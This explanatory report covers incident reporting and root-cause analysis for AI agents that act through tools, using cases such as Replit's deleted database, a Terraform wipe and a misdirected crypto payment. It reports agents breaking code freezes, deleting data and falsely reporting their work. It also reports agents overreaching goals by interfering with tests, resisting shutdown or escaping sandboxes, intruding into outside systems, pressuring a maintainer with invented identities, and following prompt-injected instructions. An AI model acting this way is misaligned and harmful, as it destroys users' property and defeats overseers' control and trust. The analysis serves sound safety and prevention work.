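# Incident reporting and root-cause analysis for AI systems that take real-world actions

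## What counts as an incident when an AI system can act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and acts on the results. Agents run commands on computers, send email, fill in web forms and authorize payments, so a mistake can delete a company's records or spend its money before anyone has read what the model wrote. Incident reporting means recording such events and passing the account to people who can act on it, through the company, a regulator or a public database. Root-cause analysis looks for the conditions that produced an incident and whose removal would prevent a recurrence. Airlines, hospitals and industrial plants have long done both, but the practice is new for AI agents, and the people developing it still disagree about which events count as incidents.

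### How an agent works

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent as a model, the scaffolding around it and the tools it can use. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot change anything else by itself. The scaffolding is ordinary code that assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. When the model's output is an instruction to a tool, the scaffolding passes it on. A tool may be a browser, a command line or a bank account, and each use of one, such as a shell command or a payment, is a tool call.

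Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a fault in a web shop. The model's first output might be a command that lists the shop's files. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the list to the model's input. From this longer input the model produces another command, perhaps one that opens a file, and later one that edits it or runs the tests. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message or the scaffolding halts it. This growing input is the model's only information about the task. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages in the terminal.

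Many tools also require credentials, such as a password, a key or a browser that is already signed in. A database carries out a command that comes with a valid key, regardless of who or what wrote it. Permissions and credentials together determine the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read or change, which can be far more than the task requires. An agent assigned to edit one web page may also have a key to the site's customer records.

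A wrong answer from a chatbot usually does harm only when somebody relies on it, but an agent can do harm directly. Its tool call runs as soon as the scaffolding passes it on, so the harm may be complete before anyone looks at the screen. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email, transferring cryptocurrency or deleting data that has no backup. The agent also usually acts under the permissions of the user or the user's employer, who may have granted the access without foreseeing the act. Server records may therefore list the command under the user's name.

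### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit lets people write, run and publish software in a web browser, and its AI agent can write most of the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software startup community SaaStr, was using it for "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and leaving the code to the model. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. He was delighted at first, and ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. By 18 July he was complaining that the agent covered up faults with fake data and false reports. The agent then deleted his production database, which held the live records.

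Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. By SaaStr's own account, he had repeated the order many times, eleven of them in capital letters. The agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run "npm run db:push", according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. Developers commonly use a command of that name to make a database's structure match the code.

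The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, and the agent's permissions did not enforce it. The agent could write to the production database throughout because Replit then used the same database for preview, testing and the live site, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explained. SaaStr admits it had never imagined this setup. On 20 July Lemkin tried again to freeze the code, and wrote that the agent broke the freeze within seconds.

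The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database and that every version was gone. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway, and it worked. SaaStr calls the false statement deception, and several news outlets wrote that the agent had lied. The facts fit at least as well with another explanation, that the agent lacked the relevant documentation and may have produced a plausible guess. Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes, as The Stack pointed out, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents. Lemkin's screenshots record what the agent wrote, but they cannot settle which explanation is right.

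The same caution applies to the agent's account of its own motives. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's message that it "panicked instead of thinking" and its rating of 95 out of 100 for the severity of what it had done. Such an explanation is another output generated in answer to a question, so an investigator has to check it against independent records. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database instead of relying on it.

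In a public statement on 20 July, which NDTV reprinted, Masad said of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, a written investigation of what had happened. He also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code, and an automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database and only the published application to the production one. This separation protects the live data even when the model fails to follow an instruction such as the code freeze.

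Although the case is famous, public records of it are not fully reliable. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, lists it as *Incident 1152*, with five press reports and a hedged description ("reportedly deleted"). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also has an entry in its automated monitor of AI news, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). The machine-written text of that entry gives the outcome as "permanent data loss" and describes the fake data as a cover-up of the deletion. However, the data was recovered, and in The Register's chronology the complaints about fake data came before the deletion, with a database of 4,000 fictional people listed as a separate error. Such errors are common. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 records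 of agent incidents against more detailed sources and corrected 76 of them, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definition. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be:

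- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss counts as harm to property. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms but has not done so is an "AI hazard". Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, so the OECD distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether harm has occurred.

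Investigators also use "hazard" in a narrower sense. Wang and colleagues apply the word to the part of an agent's surroundings that makes an ordinary action harmful. In the Replit case, this was the database shared with the live site. This sense suits root-cause analysis better because an engineer can remove such a condition.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident more broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged, since the editors record public claims and do not rule on each one. To decide whether a system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

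Their guide defines near harm as a case where the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system prevented it. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not count. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

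The actual deletion qualifies under both definitions, even though the rollback succeeded, because neither requires permanent loss. The size of the harm is less clear. According to heise online, the application was a demo containing real data, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. But SaaStr gives roughly the same figure for the time he had spent building before the deletion, so he probably lost less than that after the rollback.

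The two definitions part company once something stops the command.

| Version of the Replit case | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Atherton and McGregor (AI Incident Database) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the live database, as happened | Incident: harm to property | Incident: harm |
| An outside engineer sees the command and cuts the connection in time | Hazard, as a near miss | Incident: near harm |
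| The platform refuses the command, as designed | Hazard, if the deletion could plausibly have gone through | Usually not an incident |
| The command wipes only a separate test copy | Hazard at most | Usually not an incident, since the error stays inside testing |

An event stopped by an approval prompt is harder to classify, and two careful editors could disagree about it. Suppose the scaffolding had required Lemkin's approval before the deletion, and he had refused. His refusal would be a human intervention, much like that of the worker who cut the robot's power. But the prompt is a built-in safeguard, and Atherton and McGregor count human operators and workflows among the possible parts of an AI system, so his refusal may not be independent of the system.

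Realised harm can be verified, and it is a workable trigger for a legal duty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) finds that most policy definitions rest on it, including the "serious incident" of the EU's AI Act, although California's SB 53 also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm. But whether harm occurs can depend on luck. In the first two rows of the table, the agent issues the same command under the same freeze with the same access, and the only difference is how alert the engineer is. An organisation that records only realised harm would lose the chance to learn from the case where no harm occurred.

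Under a wide definition, a public database could be hard to use, because permission systems may routinely refuse commands from agents and every refusal would be recorded. Excluding events that a safeguard stopped is therefore sensible for a public database, but it is a poor rule for a company's internal records, where a run of blocked deletions is an early warning. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses as part of their monitoring, and that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

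### What reports are for

Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting, but its vocabulary differs from the OECD's. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, from the AI Incident Database, explains that in aviation an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone. The American aviation regulator keeps flight data and expert investigations of both accidents and incidents in a shared database. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the AI Incident Database credits part of the gain to this self-examination. The figure doesn't isolate that part, because aircraft also improved over those decades.

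Ezell and colleagues distinguish two uses of such records. One is to review a single case. Aviation investigators do this by sorting causes into four levels: the unsafe act, its preconditions, supervision, and the organisation. In the Replit case, the unsafe act was the database command, and the shared database was a precondition. The missing approval step was a failure of supervision, and the company's decision to offer this arrangement to customers with no coding experience belongs to the organisational level. A report that stops at "the agent ignored instructions" covers only the unsafe act, so readers are likely to conclude that the remedy is a stricter instruction.

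Reports are also useful when read together, because a single deletion might be a freak event. The editors of the AI Incident Database linked the Replit entry to another from the same month, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. Similar harm from two companies' products is a reason to look for conditions the products share, and neither company could do that from its own records alone.

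How much people learn from incidents also depends on the design of the reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and treats the policy goal, the enforcement of reporting, the anonymity of reporters and the action taken after a report as separate choices. These choices can conflict, because a regulator needs names to hold someone responsible, but an engineer who has just avoided a disaster may speak more freely if allowed to remain anonymous.

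### The order of the work

The first step is containment, which means stopping the incident from doing further damage through steps such as withdrawing the agent's credentials. The investigator then preserves the evidence before anyone repairs anything, because a repair can destroy it. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a Replit rollback discards the AI conversation context along with the database changes, so restoring the data can also erase part of the record of the loss.

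The investigator uses the preserved evidence to reconstruct the sequence of events and look for the contributing factors, which are the conditions that together produced the harm. The resulting explanation is still a hypothesis. To test it, the investigator removes the suspected cause and checks whether the harm stops, as Wang and colleagues did when they rebuilt the Replit case with and without the shared database.

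The full report comes last because it depends on all the earlier steps, but the law often requires a first version much sooner. Sidhu and colleagues list deadlines of two to fifteen days under the EU's AI Act, and of 24 hours under SB 53 when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An organisation may therefore have to file while investigators are still reconstructing events, so its first report has to separate what the evidence supports from what is still a guess.

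## The harms agents have caused and the mistakes behind them

Data loss, as in the deletion of Replit's database, is the most common harm when agents hurt real users. Agents have also disclosed secrets, made unapproved changes, sent money to the wrong place, caused outages and intruded into other organisations' systems. Investigators cannot tell from the kind of harm alone which mistake caused it. For example, two cryptocurrency wallets can lose similar sums, one because a thief planted an instruction and the other because the agent misread its own balance. The two problems need different fixes.

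### Kinds of harm

In February 2026, one command removed the systems behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform that held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its operator, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his servers and databases with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what it has created in a "state file", and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer.

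Without the file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev cancelled the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the whole course platform. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to finish the job. Grigorev found this logical and let it run. At about 11 p.m. on 26 February, the command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

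Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev himself listed more causes: he had let the agent run Terraform commands for him, had never fully tested his backups and had too little protection against deletion. He had also put both websites into one Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Earlier that week Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent she ran on her own Mac mini, had deleted emails from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post that Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the scaffolding replaces older parts of an overlong input with a shorter summary. Yue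 says her instruction got lost in this step. A screenshot shows the agent issuing further deletion commands from 6:01 to 6:03 p.m. while she typed increasingly urgent orders to stop.

The lost instruction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files before the incident, and that she wrote afterwards that she might have missed something. It is also uncertain how many emails the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) wrote that it deleted her entire inbox, whereas Wang and colleagues put the number at more than 200.

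Misdirected payments are harder to undo. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde. In February 2026, a stranger on social media asked it for 4 units of the cryptocurrency Solana, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent instead sent its entire holding of another token. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000. Pash put it at roughly $450,000, and a CoinDesk headline cited by Wang and colleagues gives $250,000.

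Accounts of the cause differ too. Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to a token amount in the wrong unit. Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, blames a session reset. By his account, a stranger had given the agent 5% of the token's total supply days before it bought about $300 worth itself. The agent checked its balance only after buying and found 52 million tokens. Because of the reset, the gift was no longer in the model's input, so the agent treated the whole balance as its recent purchase and sent all of it. A cap on payment size would have stopped the transfer in either case, while the value of clearer units or better memory depends on which account is right.

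Some financial losses build up slowly. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects complaints about coding agents from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. In one, a user had asked Claude Code to set up cloud systems for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, and the user found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

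The same collection includes cases in which agents disclosed secrets or made unauthorised changes. In one, a user wanted to know why a web service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's computer for credentials, found production secrets and put them into a test request, which left them in an outside service's logs. In September 2025 another user told an agent to add code to a live application without modifying anything already there. The agent edited a configuration file anyway and wrongly reported that it had reverted the edit. It also added a library that did not work on the hosting platform. The application crashed, and the user had to urgently restore an earlier version.

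Agents have also intruded into outside organisations' systems. In July 2026 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's disclosure, they got into several of its internal clusters over one weekend, and into datasets and credentials there. In September the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. Wang and colleagues, who list both cases, note that the agents attacked Hugging Face while working on their evaluation tasks, without an attacker directing them.

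### Root causes in 199 incidents

Wang and colleagues had 253 records of incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept 199 verified ones in which an action the agent chose led to the harm or served an attacker, and left out cases in which a vendor's own infrastructure failed or an agent simply did what a malicious owner wanted. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199, more than agents in any other setting.

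The catalogue has 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 5 to almost 14. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59.

Each incident has one root-cause label, which records why the agent's action did harm.

| Root cause | What went wrong | Incidents |
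|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent followed text from a web page, email, document or similar source as an instruction, as in prompt injection | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require | 27 |
| Goal overreach | It went beyond its task to reach its goal, for example by interfering with tests, resisting shutdown or getting out of a test environment | 27 |
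| Wrong target | It aimed an action at the wrong place, person or sum, such as the live database instead of a test copy | 25 |
| Untrusted component | It used a tool or package that was malicious or had changed since its approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner, such as a code freeze | 8 |
| Fabrication | It stated false facts, policies or results, and someone relied on them | 6 |
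| Failure escalation | Its attempt to recover from an error grew into the harm | 2 |
| Manipulation | A person or another agent persuaded or pressured it in conversation | 1 |

When a report names several causes, the labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision. Deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the user's request was unclear, and "unchecked authority" applies only when no other label fits. Under this rule, the DataTalks.Club incident is a "wrong target" case. The label is fair, but it leaves out the untested backups and the shared setup, which an aviation investigator would record as preconditions or failures of supervision. The counts therefore describe what agents did wrong but are a poor guide to what their owners should change.

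The labels are also less certain than the table makes them look. Two language models from different vendors assigned them, and a third settled disagreements. One of the researchers then read 30 incidents and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels in every one. But in a stricter check, a model relabelled the 72 incidents with real-world harm without seeing the earlier labels, and it chose the same root cause in only 55. Yue's emails show how an incident can fit more than one label. Her agent broke an explicit rule, but the rule had probably dropped out of its input by then, so one could argue that the agent didn't disregard it. Differences in labelling could therefore account for the gap between 27 and 25 in the table, but not the gap between 82 and 27.

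### Why demonstrations and real losses differ

Prompt injection leads the table because the catalogue mixes different kinds of evidence, and demonstrations have very little in common with real losses. In 72 incidents, the agent did harm in the wild, meaning outside research demonstrations and tests that stayed contained. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on sale. The remaining entries are 28 incidents from vendors' evaluations and 10 attack campaigns from threat reports.

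| | Demonstrated attacks | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 89 | 72 |
| With an attacker | 88 | 10 |
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |
| Most common harm | Disclosure, in 44 of the 76 prompt injections | Data loss, in 32 |

The most common causes of incidents in real-world use were wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21), followed by goal overreach (10) and instruction disregard (7). Almost every wrong-target incident in the catalogue caused a real loss.

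Much of the difference comes from what researchers look for. Security researchers study what a stranger could make an agent do. They can plant text on a web page, adjust it until the agent follows it, and publish the result as a flaw for the vendor to fix. Nobody is likely to design a test around an old laptop, a missing state file and an owner saving $10 a month. Academic research has a similar gap. Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 papers on the safety of code-writing models and found ten on copyright violations but none on destructive operations, although their GitHub sample had one copyright case and 134 destructive ones.

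Visible losses are also more likely to be reported. The owner of a vanished database notices quickly and may write about it, as Grigorev did. A company whose agent has passed a document to a thief may never find out, or may prefer to keep quiet. The count of 2 prompt injections among 72 real losses therefore probably understates how often such attacks succeed. The catalogue also keeps the 10 attack campaigns separate from the 72. With them included, 62 of 82 incidents, or about three-quarters, still had no attacker.

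Attackers have caused real losses. In May 2026 somebody sent a Morse code message to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and a linked payment agent called Bankrbot transferred tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). A demonstration is good evidence that such an attack can work, and a bank should act on it before suffering an attack itself. But a filter for planted instructions would not have helped DataTalks.Club, where nobody had planted any.

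Goal overreach accounts for 21 of the 30 incidents from vendors' own evaluations, compared with 1 of the 67 involving coding agents. Evaluators often set difficult tasks to see how far a model will go, so they are well placed to find agents that leave their scope but unlikely to find ones that confuse two databases.

### Coding agents in fault reports and everyday sessions

Two studies of coding agents use samples that do not depend on press coverage. Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 issues (fault reports that users file on GitHub) from the repositories of 13 code-writing models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure and selected 789, of which human readers confirmed 547.

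An issue could have several labels. The most common was violating a user's constraints, which applied to 221 issues (about 40%). Destructive operations appeared in 134 issues and bypassed authorisation in 100. In 86, the agent claimed to have done work or checks without evidence that it had. Al Hasan and Biswas call this "deception", but use the word only for the observable output. They rated 326 of the failures (nearly 60%) as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. More than 65% of the incidents occurred while agents were fixing bugs or setting up or configuring software.

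People usually file a fault report when something has gone badly enough to justify the effort, so severe failures are bound to be over-represented. Al Hasan and Biswas say they cannot estimate failure rates because they have no count of the tasks that went well. Many of the issues concern Claude Code, which they attribute to its popularity and busy issue tracker. Prompt injection is missing from their leading categories because the study was designed to find harm during ordinary use, so its absence is not evidence that it is rare.

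*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 whole sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. The sessions came from developers who had made their logs public, covered 1,639 repositories, and dated from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

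The percentages in this study are shares of those episodes, and an episode can have more than one label:

- violation of a developer's constraint: 38.3%;
- inaccurate reporting by the agent on its own work: 22.6%;
- overreach, in which the agent goes beyond the request: 10.2%;
- operational errors, such as malformed commands and wrong paths: 2.9%.

The 10.2% represents about 1,640 episodes, and a long session can contain several, so it is not the share of sessions in which agents overreach.

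In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.4% the agent damaged a system in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. For example, agents published a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. Nine of the 11 affected the wider project or something outside it, whereas the milder damage was mostly confined to the code.

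That is about one episode of lasting damage per 1,900 sessions, but the figure is rough. The model that graded severity agreed with human experts on only 64% of a sample. The logs also don't record what happens after the chat ends, and a developer who has just lost a database may well leave the chat to call the hosting company.

The low figure also depended on people paying attention. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent put things right after someone objected in 91% and corrected itself in 3%. The study counted only episodes that included an objection or correction, which inflates the first share. Even so, nobody is there to object when an agent works overnight. For command-line agents, which developers tend to give larger tasks, 7.8% of damage cases involved damage outside the project, compared with 1.6% for agents inside a code editor.

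The two studies report similar rates of broken constraints, 40% and 38%, but instruction disregard makes up only 4% of the incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued. Different definitions explain much of the gap. Al Hasan and Biswas, like Tang and colleagues, count a broken constraint whatever else went wrong, and Tang and colleagues count it even when it caused only annoyance. Wang and colleagues require harm or a successful attack and give each incident only one label, so an incident in which an agent ignores an instruction and then deletes the wrong database can be labelled "wrong target" instead.

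### How often agents cause harm

None of these samples shows how likely a particular agent is to do harm in a particular task. The catalogue's growth from 63 to 136 incidents could come from more dangerous agents, wider use or more press coverage. Tang and colleagues found that coding agents' problems per developer message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Incidents could still have risen over that period if the use of agents grew faster than their reliability. The catalogue's totals also don't show which vendors are safer. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, but Wang and colleagues suspect that such counts follow the size and openness of each company's user base.

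A test with a known number of runs shows how often incidents occur, but its conditions may be unlike normal use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people or organisations on the live internet, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

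In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, so the OECD would probably class the case as a hazard. The AI Incident Database could list it as near harm because an outsider intervened.

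The rate of 10 in 122 cannot be applied to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its intended limits. The 10 runs were also not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

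## How fast errors spread and how to stop them

An agent can finish doing damage before anyone notices. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The figures come only from that post, which is no longer online but was the source for TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The figures are still good enough to estimate how much a quicker reaction would have saved.

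The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the work went well, but while rebuilding a testing environment the agent encountered Windows junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like an ordinary one. It treated them as real folders and followed them into the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, attributes the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written. The script could delete files quickly because the model did not have to choose each one.

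### Reach, rate and reaction time

If damage proceeds at a steady rate, the loss is the smaller of two amounts:

loss = min(reach, rate × (time to detect + time to stop))

In this case, reach is the number of files the script could delete, and rate is the number it deleted per second. The script deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. If the developer had noticed after 30 seconds and stopped the script 10 seconds later, it would still have deleted 466 × 40, or about 18,600 files, which is almost 40% of the total. Few people react that quickly unless they are watching the screen.

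The table compares the reported case with two precautions. One slows deletion to 10 files a second, and the other confines the agent to a test folder of 500 files.

| Time until the script stops | Files lost, as reported | With deletion slowed to 10 a second | With reach limited to 500 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4,700 | 100 | 500 |
| 40 seconds | 18,600 | 400 | 500 |
| 103 seconds | 48,000 | 1,030 | 500 |
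| 1 hour | 48,000 | 36,000 | 500 |

Without a limit on how many files the script can reach, someone would have to stop it within 1.1 seconds to keep the loss to 500 files, which no person can do. The limit also works overnight, when nobody is there, whereas slowing the deletion helps only if someone uses the extra time to stop the script.

To help here, a speed limit would have had to apply to the deletions themselves. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggest in *Deployment corrections* that AI developers respond to some incidents by capping how many outputs a model can produce per hour. That cap would not have slowed the deletions, because a single output can start a script that deletes everything.

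The formula leaves some things out. It treats all files as equally valuable, although the developer also lost the project's version history, which may have hurt more than losing many of the files. It also counts only the 48,000 files as within reach, though the disk may have held more. Reaction time also matters a great deal when damage is slow. The agent that chose an oversized database came nowhere near its owner's credit card limit, and the charges kept mounting because nobody checked for six months. AISI took three days to notice its agents' actions on the live internet but less than an hour to stop them, so better detection would have helped far more than a faster shutdown.

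Limiting an agent's reach also has a drawback, since an agent without access to the live database cannot fix a fault in it. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent cannot use and requiring a person's approval for destructive commands and payments. For most work, this seems worth the daily inconvenience to the owner because it avoids a loss that no alarm could have prevented.

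### How one error grows

Some incidents consist of a single command. Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a user who asked OpenAI's Codex for a short script to remove Python's cache folders. The script used a backslash to escape the quotation marks around a folder's path, but one Windows program passed the path to another that read the backslash differently. The script deleted the contents of the user's F: drive, including project files. At the software company PocketOS, a deletion took nine seconds. There is almost no time to interrupt such incidents, so only a limit or an approval step set up beforehand can help.

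Loops and retries can turn a small error into a large one. Retrying is often sensible. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that 19.7% of serious incidents in Microsoft's services resolved themselves, for example because software retried after increasingly long pauses. Retrying does harm when the first attempt worked but the confirmation got lost. An agent might pay a $900 invoice, receive a timeout error from the bank and pay again. After five attempts, it has paid the supplier $4,500. A bank can prevent this by requiring a unique identifier for each payment and ignoring requests that repeat one, and the scaffolding can limit the number of attempts.

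Attempts at recovery can do more damage than the original error. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the agent was trying to undo a mistake when it mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. An agent that is wrong about where its files are will probably still be wrong when it attempts a repair. The catalogue by Wang and colleagues has only 2 cases of "failure escalation", but this probably understates the problem, because a repair that deletes the wrong folder could just as well count as "wrong target".

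A backup doesn't protect data if the agent can delete it. In the case of the 48,000 files, the version history was in a Git repository on the same computer, and the deletion damaged the repository so badly that the developer could not recover the history. Other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote copy. Grigorev had the same problem on a larger scale, since the command that removed his course platform's database also removed its automatic backups.

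When several agents share a credential, each one gains access that only the others need. If ten agents use one key, the key needs enough permissions for all ten jobs, so an agent that only writes invoices may also be able to delete customer records. A shared key also slows the response to an incident, because investigators cannot tell from server records which agent used it, and revoking it stops the other nine. Agents can end up sharing access without anyone deciding that they should. At AISI, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

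Finally, many copies of an agent may run with the same model and settings. If a setting is wrong, every copy that meets the same situation can make the same mistake, and the rate of damage multiplies by the number of copies. Older automated systems have had the same problem. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began trading with new order-routing software, which it had installed on only seven of its eight servers. The new orders triggered old code on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, that server sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, but this made it worse because those servers then ran the old code too.

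### Errors that pass between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents that read each other's output. Whether the agents multiply an error or correct it depends largely on where it enters the system.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three models and six ways of organising the team, and ran each question with and without a planted error. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it was in one agent's input.

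The largest of the three models was the most accurate when the shared input was correct, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the input was wrong. How the agents were organised mattered more than which model they used. With Qwen2.5-14B, one of the two smaller models, Yu and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 38% to 8% in a team whose agents were linked in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked in rounds of feedback.

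An error that starts with one agent can spread to others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants an error in the first agent's instructions and tracks the share of agents that adopt it. In chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, the share rises step by step. In the paper's model, agents are also more likely to accept a false statement when they receive it from several others. For example, if each message had an independent 20% chance of convincing an agent, three messages would have a 1 − 0.8³ chance, or about 49%.

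Some evidence points the other way. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains with three models. They split each answer into single claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, so the later agents removed many unsupported claims. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a small net loss from teamwork, with error rates about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent. Teams that included a checking step contained errors better than teams whose agents worked separately.

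These results conflict less than they seem to. The agents studied by Jamshidi and colleagues had a basis for correcting earlier answers because they all saw the original question and could draw on their own knowledge. An agent has much less to go on when its instructions or shared input contain the error. However, all four studies mainly measure the quality of text or answers, which a second agent can correct afterward. Since it cannot correct a payment that has already gone out, an agent that checks others' work is most useful before the tool call.

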